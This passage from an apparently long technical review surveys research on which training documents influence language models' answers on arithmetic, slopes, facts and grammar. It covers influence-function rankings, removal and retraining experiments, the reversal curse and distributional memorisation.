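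A document that states an answer may rank highly for another reason. The second-ranked document for (5 − 3) × 12 was a worksheet on the order of operations. One of its solutions requires working out 5 − 3, but the worksheet was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so it was probably influential because it showed how to work through brackets and multiplication.

### Formulas and code for slopes

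The top documents for slope questions often explained how to find a slope. One contained a JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line through them. Another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. Documents with a formula or code for the slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger model.

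These were mostly the same few documents appearing for different questions. Ruis and colleagues identified 20 of them, seven with code and 13 with equations. On the smaller model, 18 of them appeared in the top 100 a total of 38 times. On the larger model, eight appeared 51 times, an average of about six questions each.

The researchers also compared the sources of the top documents with the mix of sources in the training data. Among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions, StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared 50 times as often as expected for the smaller model and 62 times as often for the larger. Other sources of code appeared about twice as often as expected. The top documents for factual questions came disproportionately from Wikipedia and from a collection of mathematics and trivia.

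Ruis and colleagues take this as evidence that code is important for mathematical reasoning, but two of their other results make this less certain. Code was over-represented to about the same degree among the documents with the most negative influence, which made the completions less likely. Code and StackExchange were also over-represented for the reasoning controls, which required no calculation. Code may therefore affect how a model writes step-by-step text about numbers, whether or not it improves the calculation.

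### Whether reasoning draws on more documents

A "more general" set of documents can mean one that helps answer many questions or one that contains many documents. The correlations and the recurring slope formulas are evidence that the set is general in the first sense. They don't establish that it contains many documents, because 20 questions that all depended on the same eight pages would also be highly correlated.

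Influence was, however, slightly more concentrated for reasoning questions than for factual ones. For questions the larger model answered correctly, the slope of score against rank averaged −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts. On the fitted lines, the document at rank 500 would have about 11 per cent of the top document's score for a reasoning question and about 14 per cent for a factual one. The smaller model showed a weaker difference for correct answers (−0.36 against −0.34), which disappeared when the researchers included its wrong answers.

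Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that noise might explain this, since the top document for the question with the steepest line described a lunar eclipse. But they point out that noise should affect factual questions too. They also suggest that a model may need to encounter a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. The repeated answers to the Everest question fit this explanation.

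Part of the correlation comes from the layout of the answers. On the larger model, two slope questions whose completions differed only in their numbers correlated at 0.89. On the smaller model, two slope questions with the same formula and the same answer, −22, correlated at only 0.55, apparently because one completion had fewer line breaks. The arithmetic questions (5 − 3) × 12 and (4 − 2) × 15, which have the same layout and both require multiplying 2 by another number, correlated at 0.94.

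The researchers accept that layout matters but argue that it can't be the whole explanation. Two controls with almost identical wording, one about children on a bus and one about marbles in a jar, had a correlation of 0.38, the highest they found for any pair that included a control. This shows that similar wording alone doesn't produce correlations of 0.9. But the completions for those controls were single sentences, whereas a slope solution repeats the same layout over many lines. A better control would have used a different procedure with an equally long layout.

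The controls also weaken the argument from influence per nat. Both sets had higher and more variable influence than the reasoning questions, even though they required neither recall nor reasoning. Ruis and colleagues reasonably cite this as evidence that the reasoning questions' low influence isn't due to their superficial appearance, but it doesn't explain why the factual controls had influence similar to that of real factual questions. High influence per nat can't be a sign of recall if it also appears when a model copies an answer from the prompt.

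Dividing influence by the nats in the completion may partly explain the difference between the two kinds of question, because it raises the scores for answers that a model can copy with near certainty. If a document helps with only one step of a worked solution, its influence is still divided by the nats in all the steps. Low influence per nat might therefore reflect the length and variety of the completion as well as how the model solves the problem.

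The most serious limitation is that the sample may have missed a few rare documents from which the models learned arithmetic and slopes. If so, the opposite conclusion would hold, and reasoning would depend on sparse, infrequent data. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the top documents were relevant and many answers in the sample ranked low. They also note that questions of the same type had strongly correlated scores, and that the controls, which looked similar, didn't show the same patterns.

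They add that a model would hardly need rare documents to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers, because these operations are among the most common in any large collection of text. This argument is persuasive for arithmetic. For slopes, the recurring formulas show that the sample contained relevant documents, but more influential ones may exist outside it.

Sindlinger and colleagues make a different objection, which is that studies of pretraining data, including this one, assumed that influence functions work as intended without verifying that high-scoring documents have the property that matters to the model's answer. The removal tests by Ruis and colleagues answer this objection only for fine-tuning data. They leave out the influence of fine-tuning data on the answers, citing earlier work in which fine-tuning mainly strengthened abilities that a model already had.

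They describe their findings as evidence rather than proof and claim only that a model can in principle reason by combining information from documents about related procedures.

### Experiments that control what a model learns from

Several later studies avoid the sampling problem by controlling the training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) does this for slope calculations. In a typical run, the model was trained on fewer than 3.5 million different slope problems, less than 5 per cent of those possible, but it got 60 per cent right when tested on problems drawn from the full range. It could not have reached that level by memorising individual answers. This supports the idea that a model can learn a slope procedure from examples, though it doesn't show which examples matter or how many a given answer depends on.

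Formulas and functions raise a further question, because they describe a procedure without carrying it out. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, a study that Laura Ruis co-wrote, tested whether a model can learn to apply a function after training only on its code. They generated short Python functions that combine arithmetic with loops and conditions, so that a model could not already know them. Training had two stages:

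1. The model trained on the code of 100 functions, together with worked examples of each one.
2. It then trained on the code of 100 other functions, with no examples of what they do.

After both stages, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an openly available model, applied the functions from the second stage with an average accuracy of 37 per cent, without their code in the prompt. With either stage alone, accuracy was low or negligible. In the same setting, training on one function's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 worked examples of that function. The model was still less reliable than when the code was in the prompt, and the method depended on varying the text that introduced each function.

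These results support the claim by Ruis and colleagues that a document such as the JavaScript function can help a model solve particular problems. They also show that procedural knowledge doesn't have to come from many documents. Each function in the second stage had a single piece of code, which the model processed five times. Without that code, the model presumably could not have applied the function. The model learned the general skill of turning code into behaviour in the first stage, from 30 worked examples for each of 100 functions. An answer can therefore depend heavily on one document for a particular procedure and slightly on each of thousands of others for the ability to use it.

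*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on invented algorithms in Python could also use them in programming languages left out of the fine-tuning. Some of the benefit of training on code may not require meaningful text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that small models learned multiplication better after training on carefully chosen procedural data, which is generated by simple rules, than after training on web text. Other kinds of procedural data brought no benefit. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that procedural data also improved results on tests of common-sense reasoning.

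### Which arithmetic text matters

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of arithmetic text: worked examples, isolated calculations such as 88 × 2 = 176, solutions written in sentences and solutions written as code. They trained models of 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on equal amounts of web text and artificial arithmetic, then measured the effect of each kind by removing it and continuing training. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test consisted of 200 problems in the missing order, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3.

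The larger model eventually solved all 200 questions, while models trained without the arithmetic solved none. The researchers then resumed training from the point where the larger model had solved 17, with an eighth of the text removed. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Text removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated calculations | 126 |
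| Solutions as code | 139 |
| Solutions in sentences | 144 |

Removing the worked examples stopped the model from learning to solve the test problems, but removing the solutions in code or sentences made little difference. Only the worked examples were in the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them to learn the format rather than the arithmetic. Trained models solved up to 99 per cent of problems in notation they knew, but at most 2 per cent of the same problems in ordinary English. They also failed on numbers outside the range used in training. A model can therefore generalise to new problems, and even to a new order of operations, while still depending on one way of writing them.

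This result is consistent with the finding about slope formulas, because the code in this experiment worked through particular numbers, one line at a time, and none of the four kinds of text stated a general method. In a separate experiment with the smaller models, a model trained first on code solved 130 problems, while one trained first on web text solved 26 after the same amount of arithmetic training.

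Lee and colleagues also estimated the influence of individual 512-token blocks with MAGIC, a method that follows a block's effect through each step of training. Its predictions agreed well with the effects of removing blocks and retraining over short stretches, but agreement was close to chance over a full run of the smaller model. Even over short stretches, the rankings of blocks from different runs were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09), although the kinds of text that stood out were similar across runs.

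Ruis and colleagues had one training run for each model, so the particular pages in their rankings may deserve little weight. The kinds of page are probably more reliable. But MAGIC measures something different from their rankings, which come from a finished model.

In another result, worked examples and isolated calculations were more than twice as common as expected among both the 5 per cent of blocks that helped most and the 5 per cent that did most harm. One kind of text can therefore have strong effects in both directions, as code did for Ruis and colleagues. Researchers can determine its overall benefit only by removing all of it and retraining the model.

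### Code in larger models

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models from scratch on a collection of about 10 trillion tokens, with and without its code. They replaced the removed code with more of the other text to keep the total amount of training the same. Models trained with code scored on average 14 per cent lower on mathematical tests. The difference was 47 per cent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but close to zero on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems.

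This may not conflict with the conclusion that code supports mathematical reasoning, because Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs, from which they had already stripped comments and explanations. They kept text that mixes code with prose, such as tutorials and question-and-answer pages, and they suspect that this text explains the benefits others had found. Ruis and colleagues found that StackExchange, where people usually explain their code and mathematics in words, was the most over-represented source, far more so than ordinary code sources. Both results are compatible with the view that explained, step-by-step solutions matter more than programs alone.

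The experiment also measures the effect of the data that replaced code. Without code, the models trained on more mathematics and prose, which may have raised their mathematical scores even if code did no harm by itself. Influence functions, by contrast, estimate the effect of a document without accounting for what would replace it.

### Influence on longer chains of reasoning

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied EK-FAC to fine-tuning data, which Ruis and colleagues left out. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of short mathematical solutions and programming tasks. Mathematical examples had the most influence on mathematical answers, but code had a noticeable influence too. Mathematical examples also influenced answers to programming questions, and harder problems had more influence on both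 kinds of answer.

The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 17,000 questions with long chains of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Difficult mathematical problems again had high influence on both mathematics and programming, while easy programming tasks helped most with programming. When the researchers replaced easy mathematical problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10 to 20 per cent, a difference of three problems out of 30. Accuracy on a programming test rose from 33.8 to 35.3 per cent.

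Kou and colleagues also removed single sentences from the training examples and recalculated the influence. Passages where the solution tried another approach after reaching a correct answer increased an example's influence on both mathematics and programming. Within mathematical solutions, the most influential tokens were often words that connect logical steps. This suggests that a model learns general habits of reasoning from such text as well as particular methods, which is consistent with the mixture of procedure and layout that Ruis and colleagues found.

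The study doesn't settle whether influence on reasoning is spread across many training examples. Its scores are averages over 100 correct answers, so they can't show whether a single answer depends on a few examples or whether different answers depend on the same ones. The study also considers only examples with positive influence and doesn't compare reasoning with factual recall.

### Current models and reinforcement learning

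Ruis and colleagues studied models that had undergone only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, using problems that took two or three operations on whole numbers. By late 2026, however, leading models were producing new results in research mathematics, often after long chains of reasoning. A study of 20 slope questions can't show how such a model finds a proof, or whether the proof depends heavily on a few specialised papers.

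Reinforcement learning also changes what there is to trace, because much of the training text is the model's own output. The model generates attempts at a problem, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. These attempts change as the model improves. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) proposes a framework for tracing influence in this setting, and *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examines the limits of such methods. An influential attempt may itself depend on pretraining documents, so a full explanation would have to trace both.

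There is some evidence that reinforcement learning builds on associations from earlier data. Cook and colleagues found that, after a model had trained on the code of many functions, reinforcement learning on some of them was better than supervised fine-tuning at enabling the model to apply the others. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that the first few tokens of a response can have a similar effect. When the response began with a line break and "Okay", a model without reinforcement learning did nearly as well on mathematics and programming as versions with it. Reinforcement learning made that opening more likely.

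The researchers traced the effect to an earlier stage of training by replacing "okay" with "chicken" in a mixture of 100 billion tokens and training on the result. Starting a response with "Chicken" then led the model to reason as well. The association presumably came from the word's use across many documents, so removing any one of them would have made little difference, but editing them all changed which word triggered the reasoning.

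## When influential documents do not state the answer

Reasoning alone cannot establish a person's birthplace or show that "these sketches" is correct and "this sketches" is wrong. Models learn such facts and grammar partly from text that contains them, but they also rely on sentences that mention only half of a fact or share only part of a grammatical construction. A document can also state a fact in full and have almost no effect on the model's answer.

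### Text that states a fact and text that changes the answer

The largest study of facts is by Chang and colleagues, who trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text from C4. Each fact links two entities, such as a college and its country, through one of 97 types of relation. They sampled 5,415 of 1.2 million facts, balancing common and rare ones and limiting the number that all their models got wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model got about 71 per cent of the sample right.

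The researchers compared TrackStar with two ordinary search methods that don't use the model: BM25, which matches words, and Gecko, which compares numerical summaries of what texts mean. For each fact, they checked whether any of a method's top ten passages stated it. They also measured how much one extra training step on a passage raised the probability of the right answer. They searched all of C4 and, separately, sentences from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles.

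| Text searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank of the first passage stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten (%) | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3 | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4 | 0.31 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6 | 0.90 |
| C4 passages | BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5 | 0.83 |
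| C4 passages | Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6 | 0.54 |
| C4 passages | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5 | 2.11 |

Word search was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states the fact, but the text TrackStar chose raised the probability of the answer much more. Labels identified the Wikipedia sentences that state each fact, about 2.5 per fact on average. Even these sentences raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 points for TrackStar's choices.

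Part of this gap may arise because training on a passage that states a fact has little effect if the model has already learned that fact. The one-step test also favours TrackStar, and it can't show whether the model could have learned these facts without text that stated them.

### Names, common answers and types of relation

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten passages from C4 by what they contained. For moderately common facts, whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40 per cent of the top passages stated the fact. Another 40 per cent or so matched at least part of the name of one entity. Across the whole sample, 62 per cent of the top passages contained at least part of the answer.

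For rarer facts, partial matches made up more of the top passages. Passages that stated the fact were also less common among the top passages for the most frequent facts, those whose entities appear together at least 10,000 times. Some of these frequent facts are errors in the automatically collected dataset, which treats the common noun "city" as a place in a particular country. The model probably learned others too early for them to leave much trace in its final gradients.

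Many of the influential passages that didn't state the answer still made it more likely in a more general way. For example, when the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political science professor in California. It presumably strengthened the association between the name and Ethiopia. For the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, which mentions neither Munich nor Germany but is also about an orchestra. For a question about one man's native language, an influential passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which a reader could guess that he spoke Dutch.

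Other passages repeated a common answer. When the model gave the language of "Présent" as English instead of French, one of the top passages repeated many times that an entry was available only in English. A few top passages were irrelevant. For example, a top passage for the city where Cadillac began was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics.

Associations like these support wrong answers as well as right ones. The model got 1,592 of the facts wrong, and only 7 per cent of the top passages for these wrong answers stated the model's answer. In many of those cases the answer was arguably correct. For example, the model's answer for Ricky Gervais was "actor", but the dataset expected "comedian". Far more of the passages matched only part of an entity's name, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information. Some of its right answers may be guesses too, and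 influence scores can't distinguish these from recalled facts.

Sindlinger and colleagues found the same pattern using K-FAC instead of TrackStar. Most of their top sentences for the Wikipedia facts mentioned only one entity.

### Taking the text away and training again

Retraining can show whether a model needs such text in order to learn a fact. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with OLMo 2, a family of openly available models whose developers also published the training data and saved copies of the models from different points in training. The researchers retrained only a short stretch of the process:

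1. They found facts that the model first got right at one saved point and continued to get right until a much later one.
2. They returned to the saved point just before the model learned those facts.
3. In the training data for the next stretch, they replaced documents that mentioned the facts' entities with unrelated documents, nearly always of exactly the same length.
4. They trained the model on the altered data and tested it on the same facts.

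The stretch was 500 training steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They ran each version five times to allow for variation between runs.

They first replaced only the documents that mentioned both entities, which made up 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of the data. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer for the type of relation. When they replaced every document that mentioned either entity, the model didn't learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, even though this replaced 17 to 44 per cent of documents.

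Documents that mention only one of the entities therefore seem to help a model learn a fact, though the experiment can't show how. The model might combine information from several documents, or it might need to learn a name before it can associate a fact with it. The earlier training data, which the experiment left unchanged, might also have nearly taught the model some of these facts. The researchers also moved documents that mentioned both entities to an earlier part of training, and the model then learned many of the facts sooner, but not all of them.

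They repeated the experiment with multiple-choice exam questions, many of which don't concern a pair of entities. For each question they used BM25 to find the 1,000 best-matching documents in the stretch and replaced them. This cut accuracy from 90 to 48 per cent on the SciQ science questions that the smaller model had just learned. Replacing documents chosen by a method that compares meanings cut it only to 59 per cent. Word search can therefore find text that matters for learning, even though the documents it found had only a modest effect on the finished model that Chang and colleagues tested. Nadkarni and colleagues didn't try an influence method, so the two approaches haven't been compared on this test.

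Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from a much longer stretch of training. They trained an English-only model with 572 million parameters on a further 60 billion tokens of Persian to test whether it could answer in Persian using facts it had learned in English. This meant keeping 500 chosen facts out of the Persian text. Removing every sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact took out only 0.6 per cent of the text and left the model with usable information about the facts. They then removed every sentence that mentioned the subject of a fact, such as the person whose place of death they were asking about. After that, the model could no longer give most of the facts in Persian, although it knew them in English.

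Their results also show that association can raise a model's score. Each question offered one right answer and four wrong ones. Models scored much higher when the researchers picked the wrong answers at random than when they chose ones similar to the right answer. When the wrong answers are random, a model can match a Persian name to the only Iranian city on the list without knowing anything else about the person.

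Another way to break the link between a fact and its entities is to remove the names from the sentences. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and other entities throughout the training text with placeholders, each consisting of a type and a number. Each entity kept the same placeholder within a document, but placeholders had no fixed meaning across documents. They compared models trained on this text with models trained on the original. The figures below are for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

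| Test | Original names (%) | Placeholders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (LAMA), from memory | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD), from memory | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, with a relevant passage supplied | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, with a relevant passage supplied | 49.8 | 56.7 |

Without names, the models recalled almost nothing but were better at finding answers in a passage. The test itself accounts for part of the drop in recall, because the researchers also replaced the names in the questions, and no model could say where an unidentified person was born. The result still shows that learning to read a passage doesn't require the names that connect one document to another, whereas recalling a fact does.

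### Facts with no matching sentence

Models sometimes get a fact right when a search of the training data finds no sentence that could have stated it. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both entities of each fact in a multiple-choice test. They then fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer when the number of matching sentences is x:

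P(correct) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

Here L₀ allows for errors in the test, x₀ sets the starting level, and α measures how quickly a model benefits from more sentences. The best fit had L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88, so with no matching sentences the formula gives a 12 per cent chance (1 − 0.88) of a correct answer.

Some of that is luck, because the questions have about 32 possible answers on average and random guessing would be right at least 3 per cent of the time. The search also missed some statements of the facts, such as those that used a pronoun in place of a name. Christoph and colleagues suggest that the models got the rest right by making educated guesses from related facts. They didn't measure how much each of these contributed, and the 12 per cent comes from a curve fitted to all eight models together, not from a direct count. The result fits the finding by Sindlinger and colleagues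 that removing the supporting sentences left a model able to answer questions about most of the facts it had known.

### Minimal pairs

Grammar allows a cleaner test because linguists can change one feature of a sentence and leave the rest alone. Sindlinger and colleagues used minimal pairs in their grammar tests. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches".

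Dai and colleagues used pairs from BLiMP, a large English collection whose creators generated the sentences from templates. Since influence functions can't handle accuracy directly, they started with the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, and turned it into a loss:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−m)))

A small rise in the margin lowers this loss at a rate of 1 / (1 + e^m). The rate is 0.5 when the model has no preference (m = 0) and about 0.05 when it strongly prefers the right sentence (m = 3). The ranking therefore favours training sentences that raise the margin on pairs where it is low.

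The researchers call sentences that contain a construction direct evidence, and they identified these with hand-written rules. The indirect evidence is the 60,000 influential sentences that they removed for each phenomenon, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They retrained the model from the same starting parameters on the remaining sentences, in the same order, and tested it on pairs they hadn't used for the ranking. They did this for five models of 67 million parameters that differed only in their starting parameters.

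Removing any 60,000 sentences might lower accuracy, so they also removed random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. Accuracy fell further when they removed the indirect evidence than when they removed random sentences, for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences that BM25 chose for sharing words with the test pairs also lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence, so shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain the effect.

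For the five phenomena with at least 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, removing a random 60,000 of those sentences lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect ones. The comparison is uneven because the researchers selected the indirect sentences for their influence but the direct ones at random, and often left plenty of direct evidence in the corpus. It therefore doesn't show that a typical indirect sentence contributes more to accuracy than a typical direct one. Direct evidence was more common among the 60,000 most influential sentences than in the corpus as a whole. Its median share of the 60,000 was 5.7 per cent and its maximum 34.1 per cent.

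The largest losses were generally in phenomena that the models had barely learned. On one type of question, they chose the grammatical sentence only 31 per cent of the time even with all the training data, worse than guessing. Dai and colleagues suggest that these weak preferences depend on a small set of sentences or on superficial regularities. They also point out that removing the sentences may only shift a preference tied to BLiMP's templates. But the models could also lose accuracy on a phenomenon where they scored well. They scored 82 per cent on one that depends on the word "only", yet lost 42 points more when the indirect evidence was removed than when random sentences were removed.

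A set of 60,000 sentences is small compared with the corpus but far too large to show reliance on a few examples. The study can't show how evenly the influence was spread within that set, because Dai and colleagues normalised each score by the size of the sentence's gradient.

### Shared structure

The rules for identifying a construction have several conditions, and an indirect sentence can meet some of them. The table gives examples that ranked among the 60,000 for all five models. An asterisk marks the ungrammatical version.

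| Test sentence | Influential training sentence | What they share | What the training sentence lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" (*itself) | "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" | A reflexive pronoun whose verb has a subject | A relative clause inside the subject |
| "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her" (*herself) | "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him" | A clause beginning with "that" | A pronoun as the object of the clause's main verb |
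| "Raymond is selling this sketch" (*sketches) | "It is not positioned to compete with those products" | A word such as "this" or "those" before a noun | A noun from the test's word list |

The first training sentence links "themselves" to a plural subject. A model that learns this link from simple sentences could apply it when a relative clause separates the subject from the pronoun, even if its training data contains no sentences with that structure.

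To check whether such examples were typical, Dai and colleagues calculated the fraction of a rule's structural conditions that each sentence met. They could do this usefully for 11 phenomena. In all 11, the indirect sentences met more of the conditions than random sentences did, between 1.3 and 62 times as many, with a median of 4.7. The indirect sentences were only slightly closer to the test pairs in vocabulary, with BM25 scores 1.15 to 1.33 times those of random sentences.

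The last row of the table shows that what counts as "indirect" depends on the definition. "Those products" is an ordinary case of a determiner agreeing with its noun. It counts as indirect only because the rule for this phenomenon covers just the nouns in the test. For a few of the 15 phenomena, then, the experiment tests whether a model can apply a construction to new words, which is a smaller generalisation than learning a construction from other constructions. The researchers didn't check a sample of the indirect sentences by hand, so the rules may have missed some that contain the full construction.

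Related phenomena also shared more of their indirect evidence. On average, two phenomena in the same BLiMP category shared 11.7 per cent of their 60,000 sentences, compared with 5.8 per cent for phenomena in different categories. Two random selections of that size would share about 2.5 per cent. When the researchers grouped the phenomena by shared sentences alone, they recovered three of the five categories that had more than one member, including subject-verb agreement. The grouping also put negation together with sentences beginning "there is" or "there are", perhaps because the test sentences for both involve negation.

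### Earlier studies of indirect evidence

Earlier experiments disagree about how much a model can learn about a construction from text that lacks it. According to Dai and colleagues and Sindlinger and colleagues, Abhinav Patil and others (2024) removed the direct evidence for a range of BLiMP phenomena from a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million words. The effect on accuracy was generally modest, and they concluded that models generalise from indirect evidence. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which put an article and an adjective before a number. Their models still generalised to such phrases because of related constructions that remained in the data.

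Miyu Oba and others (2024) found the opposite when they added sentences with invented words to the training data. In sentences giving direct evidence, "loves herself" immediately followed the invented word, while in indirect ones the phrase "helping the child" came in between. Models learned from the direct sentences but failed to generalise from the indirect ones.

These results may conflict less than they appear to, because the two experiments test different things. Patil and others removed a construction but left the model with millions of sentences that used the same words in other ways, so they tested whether a large body of related text can make up for a missing construction. An invented word appears only in the few sentences that the researchers add, so that experiment tests whether a model can learn the properties of one new word from very little text.

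Sindlinger and colleagues raise the possibility that accuracy in the removal studies stayed modestly above chance without any real generalisation, because some informative combinations of neighbouring words remained in the text. In their own removal experiments, accuracy mostly fell to about chance or below, but they had deliberately chosen properties likely to depend on specific sentences. A model may be able to learn some constructions indirectly but not others.

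Dai and colleagues went further than the earlier removal studies by identifying particular sentences that lack the construction and showing that models trained without those sentences do worse. However, they used the same rules and training corpus as Patil and others, so any flaws in those rules would also affect their result.

### Facts stated in the wrong order

Grosse and colleagues found that even text containing the answer had almost no influence on the completion when it stated the fact in the reverse order from the query. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Poland is" and the completion is "Warsaw". The sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" contains the answer, but it trains a model to predict "Poland" after "Warsaw" rather than "Warsaw" after "Poland".

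Training experiments confirm this effect without relying on influence estimates. Lukas Berglund and others called the problem the reversal curse, and *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) explains how their test works. In it, the researchers invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of the film "A Journey Through Time", so that no other text can supply the answers. They fine-tune a model on sentences that always put the name before the description, then give it the description and ask for the name. Models that have learned the fact in one direction typically fail in the other.

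*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every swapped sentence is a fair test. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" has a valid inverse because a country has one capital, but "Maria is a doctor" doesn't imply that a doctor must be Maria, so a model would be wrong to infer it.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested models with controlled sets of relations and concluded that they understand how a relation and its inverse are connected, and that their reversal failures come from the left-to-right order of training. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical.

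Some other training methods reduce the problem by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two such methods on four tests of reversal. The methods worked only when the training explicitly required the model to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. The models appeared to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries, with little sign of a single record that could serve both.

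A model may therefore depend on different documents for "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". This could also help explain the results of Chang and colleagues. BM25 ignores word order, so some of the passages it found may have stated the fact in an order that had little influence on the model's response to the prompt. They didn't report results by word order, so it is unclear how much of the gap between BM25 and TrackStar is due to word order.

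## Evidence from word counts, altered questions and edited weights

Researchers have also studied how models use their training data by comparing models' answers with word counts from the training text, changing the details of familiar problems, and removing parts of trained models. These methods don't estimate the influence of individual documents, but most of the results agree with influence studies that models draw on training data differently for facts and for reasoning. The main disagreement is over arithmetic.

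### Distributional memorisation

If a model answers by repeating common associations, it should give high probabilities to answers that often appear alongside the words of the question in its training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, call this distributional memorisation and measure it in four steps:

1. Pair short phrases from each test question with phrases from its correct answer, and keep the pairs that are close in meaning. In a translation test, for example, a pair might be a Spanish phrase and its English equivalent.
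2. Count how often both phrases appear in the same training document, and divide by the number of times the question phrase occurs. This estimates the probability of the answer phrase from counts alone.
3. Find the probability that the model gives the answer phrase when it receives the question and the correct answer up to that point.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of probabilities, which compares their rankings.

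Suppose the counts give four pairs probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, and the model gives them 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The rankings differ only in the order of the second and third pairs, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8.

The researchers applied the measure to Pythia models and the Pile, the collection of about 207 billion tokens on which those models trained.

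| Test | Distributional memorisation |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) that mainly require knowledge | Above 0.25 |
| MMLU questions that require calculation or logic | Weaker for three-word phrases, similar for five-word phrases |
| Translation (WMT) | Not significant |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | Not significant |

They also estimated influence directly for all of these tests except GSM8K, by comparing the gradient of each test answer with the gradients of 50 related documents. The documents had the most influence on trivia answers and the least on translations, which matches the order in the table.

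A missing correlation is harder to interpret than a correlation. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so anything that weakens the correlation counts as generalisation, including noise or a poor choice of phrases. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the GSM8K problems, so their results can't show how a model reasons when it succeeds. In all but the smallest models, performance on all four tests also tended to improve with the number of related phrase pairs in the training data. For translation, the researchers attribute this to models learning a more general skill from more relevant text.

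Distributional memorisation also differs from counterfactual memorisation. Self-influence is highest for text with no near-duplicates, whereas a phrase pair has a high count because it recurs, usually across many documents. A model could therefore memorise a trivia answer in the distributional sense even though no single document has much influence on that answer.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that the measure and accuracy on trivia questions can diverge during training. Their version of the measure predicts each token from the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data. On trivia questions, that run was at most five tokens long in 89 per cent of cases. The correlation rose, peaked and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy improved mainly after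 the peak. Matching short word sequences is therefore not enough to explain how the models learned facts. This doesn't contradict the results in the table, because those come from phrases that can be far apart in a document.

### How often a fact appears

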